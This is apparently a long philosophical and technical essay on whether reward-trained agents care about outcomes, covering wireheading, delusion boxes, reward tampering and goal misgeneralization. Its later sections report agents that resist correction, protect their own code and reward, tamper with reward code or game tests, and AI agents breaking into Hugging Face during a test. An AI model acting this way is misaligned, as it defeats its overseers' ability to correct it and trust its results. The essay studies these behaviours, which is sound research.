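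Arpaly and Schroeder identify a desire with the way the brain is set up to respond when it receives a reward. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, accepts the rest of the theory but identifies desire with the prediction of reward. In his examples, Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them to please her host and loves them. Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child and buys one. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but the bar is much too sweet. If desire lies in the response to getting something, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the bar he was unwrapping. Defenders of the original theory can say that Marge really wanted things that taste like chicken and did not know that frog legs do. Pober finds it more natural to say that Marge acquired a new desire and that Homer wanted the bar until he bit into it.

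Pober's argument from timing is stronger because it doesn't rely on intuitions about two cartoon characters. Desires cause people to try to get things, so they have to be active beforehand, and the response to receiving a reward comes too late to cause the trying. Pober cites a 1992 experiment in which monkeys learned to press one of two levers for apple juice when a light blinked. In early trials, their dopamine neurons, the brain cells thought to carry the learning signal, fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons fired when the light blinked.

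Arpaly and Schroeder considered this alternative and rejected it, arguing that predictions are true or false while desires are neither. Pober doesn't see why a desire could not also represent something, and the parcel robot example supports his view. The 15 in the robot's reward model is a prediction, which is false if no reward comes. The same stored number also ranks the delivery above the dock, and a ranking of that sort is neither true nor false.

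Pober's version fits Byrnes's account closely, but neither version of the reward theory requires planning. On Pober's view, a learner that responds to a cue for juice desires juice even if it never imagines alternatives. This is enough for wanting something, but it doesn't explain how the want leads the agent to choose a route it has never taken.

### Acting for reasons

The robot takes the corridor because, according to its model, the corridor leads to the address and a delivery brings a reward of 15. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that learners that search ahead in this way can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Such a learner chooses an action by representing what it would lead to and how good the results would be. Given the learner's goals, these facts count in favour of the action, and Butlin thinks that acting on such facts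 is acting for reasons.

Butlin's earlier argument from training history concerns a more basic kind of agency, which requires learning but no search. One such learning method, Monte Carlo control, doesn't require the learner to represent where its actions lead. The learner follows a policy many times, records the total reward that follows each action in each state, averages the results and shifts towards the actions with the higher averages. Butlin counts it as an agent because its actions come to depend on what they contribute to later reward. He does not generally count a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one arm never changes the situation in which the program makes its next choice.

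Butlin also explains why he does not define action by what happens at the moment of choice. AlexNet, an image classifier, and DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, both do little reasoning before producing an output. DQN estimates the total reward to follow from each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Butlin argues that an account based on present reasoning would therefore have trouble telling the two programs apart, even though they produce their outputs for very different reasons. But a functional account can distinguish them by what their numbers estimate. DQN's numbers predict future reward given an action, while AlexNet's give the probability that a picture shows a panda, so the finished programs differ as well as their histories.

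A stricter test would be an untrained robot whose engineer typed in all the right numbers by luck. It would plan the same delivery as the trained robot, for the same predicted reward. Butlin would deny that it had a goal, just as he denies agency to the chance replica in the swamp. On the functional account, it cares about the delivery as much as the trained robot does. The trained robot's history explains why its numbers suit the world it works in, while the lucky robot's numbers would suit that world by coincidence. But history doesn't help explain why either robot turns left.

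Prediction alone does not amount to caring on either view. Butlin gives the example of a chatbot that predicts very well how a user will respond to each possible message. This skill would let the chatbot act for the sake of later results only if it could also evaluate the conversations that might follow and use those evaluations to choose its words.

Instead of looking for a single dividing line, Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, measures agency on five scales:

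- *goal-directedness*: how far the system seeks out certain states and keeps to them when something disturbs it
- *autonomy*: how far it starts its own activity and relies on what it has learned
- *efficacy*: how far it affects the world without a human in between
- *planning*: how far ahead it can make decisions that depend on one another
- *intentionality*: whether it acts for reasons

The parcel robot would do well on the first three. It moves objects in the physical world, learns from experience, and starts by itself if nobody has to press a button for each job. It also reaches the upper level of goal-directedness, which Dung reserves for systems that represent the value of outcomes separately from how actions lead to them. It would get a modest score on planning for looking four steps ahead.

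Dung disagrees with Butlin about what it takes to act for reasons. Dung thinks searching ahead with a model is already what the upper level of goal-directedness consists in, so it should not also count as acting for reasons. Many philosophers require that the reasons belong to the agent itself and not just to some process inside it. Dung proposes that it is enough for a system to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons, endorsing or revising them. The parcel robot can revise the 15 when a delivery goes worse than predicted, but it cannot consider whether 15 was a good reason to go. The ability to reflect on reasons makes an agent more sophisticated about its goals, but a dog may care a great deal about going out even if it cannot reflect on why it wants to.

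### Chess engines, habits and spectators

A chess engine searches ahead, scores the results and picks the best move, yet most people would hesitate to say that it cares about checkmate. Byrnes's description excludes engines with hand-written scoring rules, because they learn nothing from reward, but this is a weak defence because MuZero plays chess and fits the description. The parcel robot would also still make tonight's delivery if an engineer stopped it learning by setting its step size to 0, so learning can't be what makes the difference at the moment of choice.

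It seems better to accept that the engine cares about checkmate in the functional sense, though this involves little. It evaluates only positions on the board. It makes no predictions about whether its opponent is enjoying the game or whether someone is about to unplug the computer, so these things cannot matter to it. Dung reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, granting chess engines a minimal degree of goal-directedness because ascribing aims to them, such as capturing the queen, can help predict their moves. The engine lacks the connection to the world that Byrnes calls "normative grounding". If its programmer entered the wrong score for a win, it would always pursue the wrong result, whereas a learner's prediction errors would tend to correct it.

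DQN raises the opposite problem. It plays well and Butlin counts it as an agent, but it has no model to plan with, so it seems unable to care about anything. A model-free version of the parcel robot would simply have stored the values 9.84 for setting off towards the address and 8.10 for heading to the dock. Both robots deliver the parcel, but if they learn that the recipient has moved away, the planner can go straight to the dock, while the model-free robot has to make some wasted trips first. Dung says that habits of this sort still show preferences between states of the world, but that only a planner's behaviour responds directly to how good those states are. A model-free learner can therefore be an agent, shaped by past rewards, without caring about a particular outcome. This applies to the simple robot because we can see its whole mechanism. In a large network trained without a world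 model, planning may arise even though no one designed it.

The philosopher Galen Strawson describes a harder case, the Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that cannot move or act at all but delight in sunshine and dread storms. Tan uses them in *Can machines have desires?* to argue that something can be a reward for a creature with no dispositions to act, and that the learning signal makes it a reward. If Weather Watchers care about the weather, then caring does not require choosing anything. Football supporters watching a match on television likewise care about a result they cannot influence. The functional account leaves such cases out because it covers only outcomes that an agent's actions can make more or less likely. One could extend it to creatures that predict and evaluate events without influencing them, but planning would then no longer be essential. As it stands, the account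 describes the kind of caring that guides action, and there may be other kinds.

### Wanting without feeling

Some philosophers think the account leaves out the most important part of desire. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it when one imagines it. *Desire's Own Reasons* describes desire as a cluster that typically includes motivation, positive feelings about the prospect and a tendency for it to occupy one's attention. When the parcel robot imagines a delivery, it computes a score of 9.84. This process has the structure Smithies describes, but the robot may feel no pleasure.

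Tan answers with evidence that wanting can occur without pleasure. In a 1991 study, people addicted to heroin could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did so for as little as 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose that gave them no pleasure and that they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. In another experiment, electrical stimulation of the brain made rats eat eagerly, but they did not lick their paws or make the tongue movements that usually accompany a taste they like.

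These findings count against the idea that people and animals want only what they enjoy getting. They are less damaging to Smithies's theory, which is about pleasure in imagining something rather than receiving it. The people who pressed the lever may have enjoyed the thought of morphine even though they didn't enjoy the dose itself. So the evidence does not rule out that human desire always involves some feeling.

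It would not follow that machines need feelings to care in the functional sense. Dung defines all five scales without mentioning consciousness, partly because researchers would otherwise have to settle which systems are conscious before they could say which are agents. On this approach, a system could conceivably score at the top of every scale and experience nothing. Dung leaves it to empirical research to determine whether such a system could actually exist or whether some forms of agency require experience.

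## The same learner when it can change its reward signal

While the parcel robot earns reward only by delivering parcels or reaching its dock, its behaviour cannot show whether it wants deliveries or reward. MuZero's chess games left the same doubt, because a win and the reward for winning always came together. An agent that can change its own reward signal can get reward without the outcome that was meant to earn it. *Wireheading* means acting to raise that signal instead of bringing about what the designers wanted it to track. The word refers to wires in the brain. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from 1954, in which rats could press a button to stimulate an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. They soon pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep.

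### A switch five steps away

Suppose a switch five steps from the robot sets its reward signal to 100. The delivery still scores 9.84 and the dock 8.10. The score for using the switch depends on how the designers built the planner.

A *signal planner* has a world model that includes its own reward circuit, and it scores each plan by the signal it expects the circuit to emit. The plan to press the switch scores 0.9⁵ × 100 = 59.0, six times as much as the delivery, so the robot goes to the switch. It could do this without ever having pressed the switch before, because reading the wiring diagram would be enough to predict the signal.

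A *standards planner* predicts future states of the world and scores them by the standards it has now, such as 15 for a parcel at its address. Even if it predicts the switch's effects exactly, a plan to press the switch scores 0, because pressing it doesn't put a parcel at its address or the robot on its dock.

Byrnes's *reward learner* also scores the plan at 0 if it has never pressed the switch, for the same reason that it drove past the miswired wall: nothing has taught it to expect a reward there. One evening it backs into the switch by accident and the signal jumps to 100. With a step size of 0.5, the predicted reward for pressing rises from 0 to 50. The next evening the plan scores 0.9⁵ × 50 = 29.5, and the robot leaves the parcel and heads for the switch. (With a step size of 0.1, one accident would raise the score only to 5.9 and the robot would still deliver. A second would raise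 it to 11.2.)

| Planner | Switch never pressed | After one press | After one press, with learning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal planner | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Standards planner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward learner | 0 | 29.5 | 0 |

Even after the accident, the reward learner and the signal planner want slightly different things. Suppose an engineer disconnects the switch, wires a door handle to the reward circuit instead, and lets both robots see the change. The signal planner goes to the handle. The reward learner still predicts 50 for pressing the switch, so it may well go to the dead switch and stop only after a press or two brings no reward. This is a devaluation test in reverse, since the experimenter removes the signal and leaves the event that used to produce it.

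*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes *environment-based* agents, which value states of the world, from *observation-based* agents, which value what they observe, like a video-game player that values the sight of a high score. If every state of the world produces a different observation, as was the case for the parcel robot until it had a switch, both descriptions fit the same agent.

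### The delusion box

The signal planner resembles AIXI, Marcus Hutter's well-known idealised mathematical model of an agent that maximises reward in an unknown environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how AIXI works. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program one bit shorter counts twice as much. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, r_k + … + r_m. No computer could run it, but it shows what perfect planning for a signal would lead to.

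In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave agents of this kind a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's senses that rewrites each observation according to a program the agent chooses. Their reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. The agent programs the box to replace the reward with 1 and can leave the rest of the observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare it to a human drug user, except that it doesn't lose its ability to reason or take in information.

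The agent does not have to be certain that there is a box. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects in such a world if it leaves the box alone. Trying the box is worth at least p × 1 per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, which generously assumes that a world without a box would pay the full reward every time. The first amount exceeds the second when

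p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the agent expects an honest average of 0.5, it will use the box by the time p passes two thirds. If it already earns 0.9, it will do so by the time p passes 0.91.

Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't help if the agent uses its observations to judge whether it has reached the goal. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent feeds itself the shortest series of observations that would count as success, if that is quicker than succeeding. Their prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each correct prediction, feeds itself observations that are easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent is the only one that doesn't keep using the box, because it would learn nothing more about the outside world from output it had programmed itself.

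An agent that has fixed its reward at the maximum can still lose that reward. Ring and Orseau add the possibility that the environment changes the agent's code. In their simple case, the environment can replace the agent with an unintelligent program that always receives a reward of 0. They argue that the best reward maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its own code intact. Most of this is informal argument rather than theorem, and it concerns agents with unlimited computing power. On a small scale, the parcel robot at its switch would have the same interest in keeping the engineer away.

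### Planning by present standards

Everitt and colleagues analyse the standards planner under the name *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents able to rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward. Write R(s; θ) for the reward in state s when the reward function has settings θ. An ordinary reward maximiser scores an imagined future by adding up

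R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₂) + … + R(sₘ; θₘ)

so it can raise the total by changing the later settings. A current-RF planner uses its present settings, θ₀, throughout:

R(s₁; θ₀) + R(s₂; θ₀) + … + R(sₘ; θ₀)

Changing the settings no longer adds to the score directly, but it can still affect the score indirectly, because the agent's settings tomorrow will determine what it does tomorrow.

A small grid world shows the difference this makes. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two settings, each +1 or −1, fix how much it earns for each rock and each diamond. The designers want diamonds, but the settings start out rewarding rocks. The agent can flip a setting by stepping on a tile, and it can have both settings corrected by visiting the square where the user stands. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best agent of each type would do:

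- An ordinary reward maximiser flips the settings until both are +1, then collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- A current-RF planner that foresees how new settings would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks.
- A current-RF planner that plans as if it would always keep its present settings neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

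So an agent can be indifferent to its reward signal and still resist correction. A parcel robot that predicted the effects of a software update might drive away from the technician so that it could keep making deliveries. Which version is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes to the reward function or about being unable to change it themselves.

The result that such planners have no incentive to alter their reward function depends on several assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world, not the agent's later reward functions. For the planner that foresees changes, the reward function must also reveal nothing about how the world works. These conditions can fail. For example, if other agents could read the parcel robot's reward function, the robot might have reason to change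 it to convince them that it would cooperate.

The standards planner also has to judge the parcel itself, not a picture of it. If its standards apply to camera images, it can meet them by taping a photograph of a delivered parcel over its lens. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, tampering with the input to the reward function. They imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. One remedy, proposed by Bill Hibbard in 2012, is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world. A robot that has covered its own lens still believes that the parcel is in its hold, so it gains no reward from the photograph.

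This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the robot's observations at least sometimes reveal whether it has done the job. The robot also needs an accurate model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but replies that agents with inaccurate models face much simpler dangers than wireheading, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

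### Whether the evidence can settle what reward is for

A standards planner that has to learn its standards from reward must work out what the reward indicates. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation could rule out the possibility that the reward indicates only itself. People may send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, but the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward.

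An article in Startup Daily presents the argument with an agent that sees its reward as a number through a camera. The number appears on a screen and shows, from 0 to 1, how good things are in the world. The agent can suppose that its goal is a high number on the screen or a high number in front of the camera. Both fit everything it has seen as long as nothing blocks the view. Now the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the screen shows 0.6. Its reward should be 0.6 if the screen counts and 1 if the camera counts. It receives 1, because its reward is by construction whatever number reaches the camera. The one experiment that could separate the two goals therefore supports the second.

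The parcel robot would try this even if it thought it fairly unlikely that only the signal counts. If it gives that idea probability p, the switch scores p × 59.0, while the delivery scores 9.84 whether or not the idea is true. The switch scores higher once p exceeds about one sixth, even ignoring the value of what the robot would learn for later evenings.

Cohen's later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, lists six assumptions behind the paper's conclusion. The agent must form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do, and it must weigh the benefits and downsides of experiments rationally. It must not start with a strong bias towards the goal its designers intended. The test must have only small downsides, the agent must have some way to intervene in its reward, and it must be able to win against people who try to stop it. Under these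 assumptions, the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, so it would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

Cohen and colleagues consider several possible solutions, including agents that plan only a short way ahead, but have concerns about each. A parcel robot that plans only four steps ahead would never consider the switch, but it also could not plan a five-step delivery. Another approach is to build the link between evidence and goal into the agent. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that treats whatever the user tells it as evidence about an intended reward function. In the grid world, it goes straight to the user to find out what to collect. But the agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn how the evidence relates to the goal, and its designers have to specify this correctly.

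The assumption about bias seems to me the weakest for learners like the parcel robot. Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to work out what its reward is for and plans accordingly. Byrnes's learner need not do this. Its predictions come from past corrections, and they may favour parcels very strongly even if the robot could state the rival hypothesis.

### Where the credit goes

Byrnes distinguishes between a weak wireheading drive, where such a learner wants more reward, other things being equal, and a strong one, where it wants only reward. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak drive, since they like to feel good but also care about other things, and he expects much the same of machines that learn in the way he describes. An unexpected reward may sometimes make the reward signal itself more appealing, but it will also add to the appeal of other things, such as food,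 friends or parcels.

Byrnes gives three reasons why the signal may get little of the credit. First, if the learning rule credits events just before the surprise, the signal comes slightly too late. Second, learning may favour predictors that are simple functions of sensory input, which could put an abstract idea such as "my reward signal" at a disadvantage. Third, learning stops once the learner predicts its rewards correctly, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers". Suppose the robot has learned to expect 15 from a delivery and later reads how its reward circuit works. It now has a second way to predict the same 15, but the prediction error is already 0, so nothing makes the circuit attractive. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*: an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

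This protection fails for the accidental press because the robot had made no prediction about it. The reward of 100 is a surprise, and the learning algorithm has to credit it to something. So *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* leaves open whether a robot that people control with a reward button would try to seize the button, and Byrnes advises against building such a robot.

Even a weak drive for signal can lead the robot to choose the switch over a delivery. Suppose its reward model gives 15 for a delivery plus 0.1 for every unit of signal it expects. The delivery then scores 10.8 and the switch 5.9, so the robot delivers the parcel. If the bonus is 0.3 per unit, the delivery scores 12.8 and the switch 17.7. The robot still cares about parcels, but it chooses the switch because the switch offers so much more signal.

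In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) takes the argument about credit further. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose someone trains a machine to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. When the button is pressed, the machine's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens whatever led it to pick up rubbish, but doesn't automatically create and strengthen thoughts about reward.

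Turner disputes the common argument that training will produce reward optimizers because it selects for high reward. He points out that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching red objects when the only rewarded goal is also the only red object. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it produced people who mostly want other things. He also thinks the argument gets little support from mathematical guarantees that learning ends in the reward-maximising policy, because they apply to learners that explore every option often enough, and a machine that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself.

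He would prevent the accidental press by keeping the button out of reach until the machine can foresee what pressing it would do. A parcel robot could then predict that one press would send it back to the switch every evening. It would judge that future by its present reward model, find no deliveries in it, and stay away. The same reasoning led the current-RF planner to avoid the user in the grid world, and it has the same drawback here. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarked that such a machine would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop others from changing its values.

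How much this conflicts with Cohen and colleagues depends on the type of agent. Turner agrees that AIXI would wirehead but thinks we can learn little from it about the machines people will actually train. In 2023 he added a note that the essay concerns *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a network directly so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. A network trained this way need not predict reward. His argument doesn't cover the signal planner, which its designers built to choose by predicted signal. The reward learner is an intermediate case, because it plans with predicted reward but its predictions are about parcels and switches.

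*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target states that an agent acts to reach from the metric that measures its success. Once training ends, the agent only pursues its targets. If it keeps learning, as people do, the metric keeps changing those targets while the agent acts on them. Because the parcel robot keeps learning, its reward function predicts its long-run behaviour better than its current targets do.

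### Language models that game their tests

Turner's argument about rubbish and bins assumed that the learner would acquire the concept of reward late, if at all. But language models are trained on text about reward and machines that pursue it before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a thought about reward that is already there. The essay did not analyse pretrained language models. Turner has since dropped the timing argument for these models and considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022.

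Critics have pointed to *reward hacking* in models such as Anthropic's Claude as evidence that language models do pursue reward. But the term covers two kinds of behaviour. A model may tamper with the signal, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. Or it may earn reward in a way its designers didn't intend, for example by writing the expected test results into a program instead of making the program work. The cheating that users saw in 2025 was overwhelmingly of the second kind, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that year, did it often. We can't infer from such cheating which kind of planner a model is. If the parcel robot's reward came from a weight sensor in the doormat, a signal planner, a reward learner and a badly specified standards planner could all leave bricks on the mat.

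Tampering with the reward signal is a more discriminating test, and Anthropic tested for it in 2024. Its researchers trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, starting with flattery. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, without having trained it to change that code. The model changed the code in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. A signal planner that understood its situation and expected no penalty should have done so nearly every time, so the result counts against a strong drive for reward in that model. It is weaker evidence against a weak drive, which other habits could outweigh in most trials, and we can infer little from it about models trained much longer or with more opportunity to plan.

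A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it wants reward for its own sake. A sentence such as "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may express that wish, but it may also be a loose way of saying "to do well", a phrase repeated from texts about AI, or part of a plan to use reward to achieve something else. When AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked, they might have wanted a high score for its own sake or only as a means to something else.

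Turner's definition suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could repeatedly let a model choose between finishing a task, which would not affect its reward signal, and raising the signal without finishing the task. They would need to vary the tasks widely and use a model that had not been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. A model that usually chose the signal would be behaving like the robot at the switch. Researchers would then have to move the wire, so that a different action raised the signal, to find out whether the model was a signal planner or a reward learner with an unlucky history.

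## Game-playing networks that were never given a planner

MuZero plans because its designers wrote a search procedure into it. Most networks that learn from reward have no such procedure. Training adjusts their weights, the numbers that determine what they compute, until their moves earn more reward, and nobody specifies how a network should choose a move. The network could end up as a compressed version of the table reader, with a good response to almost every situation and no prediction of what follows. But if planning helps to earn reward, it may have learned to plan. Its moves alone may not show whether it plans, so researchers have studied the computations inside such networks.

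### A network that plays better if it waits

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In the version researchers use, each level has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight floor. The player earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

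Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Its working memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. To update a square, a layer combines that square's previous values with the neighbouring squares, the output of another layer and the current picture of the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move and keeps its memory for the next one. A final stage uses the result to choose a move and estimate future reward. The training was model-free, and no part of the design simulates the game.

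After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A network built to simulate future moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues count success on unfamiliar levels as a sign of planning, because there are far too many possible levels to memorise. They prefer to define planning by such behaviour and ask whether a definition should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

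Another of their tests is harder to pass by imitation, because a planner should do better with more time, while a table gives the same answer however long it has. Showing the network the opening board repeatedly before it moves gives it more time. In Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%, and levels with long solutions benefited most. On the levels that the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

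The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step lowers its score by 0.1. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six thinking steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced individual circles with the same number of thinking steps, the network made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. So most of the circling seems to be a way to get more time to compute, which is worth losing a few tenths of a point if it prevents a mistake that would forfeit 10.

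### Reading the plan

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design and used probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever, and the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer held for the square. Similar probes given the picture of the board did far worse, so the network must have computed most of this information itself.

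In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels. The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4 and the player probe 72.3, on a scale where false alarms and misses both lower the score and a perfect probe gets 100. The box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Boxes move only when the player pushes them, so the network's memory contains predictions of its own future actions.

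Bush and colleagues also applied the probes after each of the network's three passes through its layers, which let them watch a plan form. Short stretches of route appeared beside the boxes and beside the targets, then grew towards each other, several at a time. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a corridor where it would have cut the player off from another box. Within a few passes, the network replaced it with a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the network first planned to send two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. When the experimenters added walls partway through a level, the planned routes changed too.

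The researchers picked out these examples, so they show what the network can do rather than how often it does it. A measurement over 1,000 levels supports them. When the network had to wait five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes, the probes' readings steadily improved at predicting what it went on to do.

### Changing the plan

A network may contain information that it never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans influence the moves. They built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They then added numbers to its memory that the probes would read as "never" on the short route and as the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random patterns of about the same strength.

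| Layer altered | Player takes long route | With random pattern | Box takes long route | With random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to send the player the other way. But this cannot explain the result for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's pattern succeeded about 20 times as often as a random one.

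The levels in this experiment were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect single moves on hard levels, and the box went in the chosen direction only 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious dead end, the figure rose to 82.5%. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

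The cases where the network did not follow an altered plan may be better evidence of a goal than the cases where it did. A network that only carried out a stored route should follow a bad route as readily as a good one. This network tended not to follow changes that would stop it finishing the level, and when it did follow one, it tended to recover. The researchers also mention a less interesting explanation. They altered the plan on only one square, so the rest of the memory still held the old plan, which contradicted the new instruction.

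### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found they could read the plan without probes. Across its three layers the network holds 96 numbers for each square, and 59 of them record parts of the plan. One, for example, is high on squares where a box will move right. When the researchers erased what these 59 numbers carried over from earlier moves, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the count of numbers erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

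The weights that connect these numbers show how a route grows. A high number for "right" on one square raises the number for "right" on the next square along, where the push would take the box. Other weights extend routes backwards from the targets or around corners. If a route runs into a wall, the number there turns negative, and the negative value spreads back along the route and erases it, so another can replace it. When two routes lead off the same square in different directions, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

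So the network has learned at least part of a world model: it contains information about where pushes lead and what blocks them. It is less clear whether the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They found no number representing the value of a whole plan, and the network did not need more thinking steps on levels where a standard search program had to do more work.

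Their 2025 paper is more positive, because it treats the plan numbers as something like values. Targets strengthen the routes that lead to them, obstacles weaken routes, and the network takes the strongest one. But these numbers leave out part of the reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a 16-step route should be worth 1 point less than a 6-step route, but length doesn't affect the strength of a finished route. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a short route connects box and target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

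Byrnes's learner predicts the reward of each plan and then chooses. The Sokoban network seems to build a route to a target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it then estimates its future reward by counting the squares on the route. Its predictions about its own pushes still determine its moves, and reward shaped how it makes those predictions. So it seems fair to say that the network cares, in the functional sense, about getting boxes onto targets. But an engineer could not edit that aim on its own, unlike the parcel robot's 15, because the weights that make targets attractive are mixed up with the weights that describe how boxes move.

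### Running past the coin

In all these experiments, the target squares were also the squares that earned reward. CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), shows what can happen when a rewarded object moves. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

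In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The networks still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

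No record of the training could have shown whether the network was learning to go for the coin or for the right-hand end of the level. Suppose one reward function gives 10 for touching the coin and another gives 10 for reaching the end. On every training level, the two give the same reward at the same moment. The learning algorithm corrects the network according to its rewards, so it would have made the same corrections under either function and produced the same network. The rewards therefore did not determine which goal the network learned. That depended on which was easier to learn, and "go right" is simpler than "find the coin and go to it".

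A very small change to the training distinguishes the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the networks went for the coin far more reliably, even though the change added little reward for seeking it. A network that always runs right will touch some misplaced coins by accident, and if it touches half of them, it misses only one coin in every 100 training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, confirmed the original result and found another remedy. A network trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

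Because agents can collect the coin by accident, the test results are also easy to misread as partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. It reports that the standard agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

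The networks might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The networks reached it 114 times, and every time they went through and kept going right.

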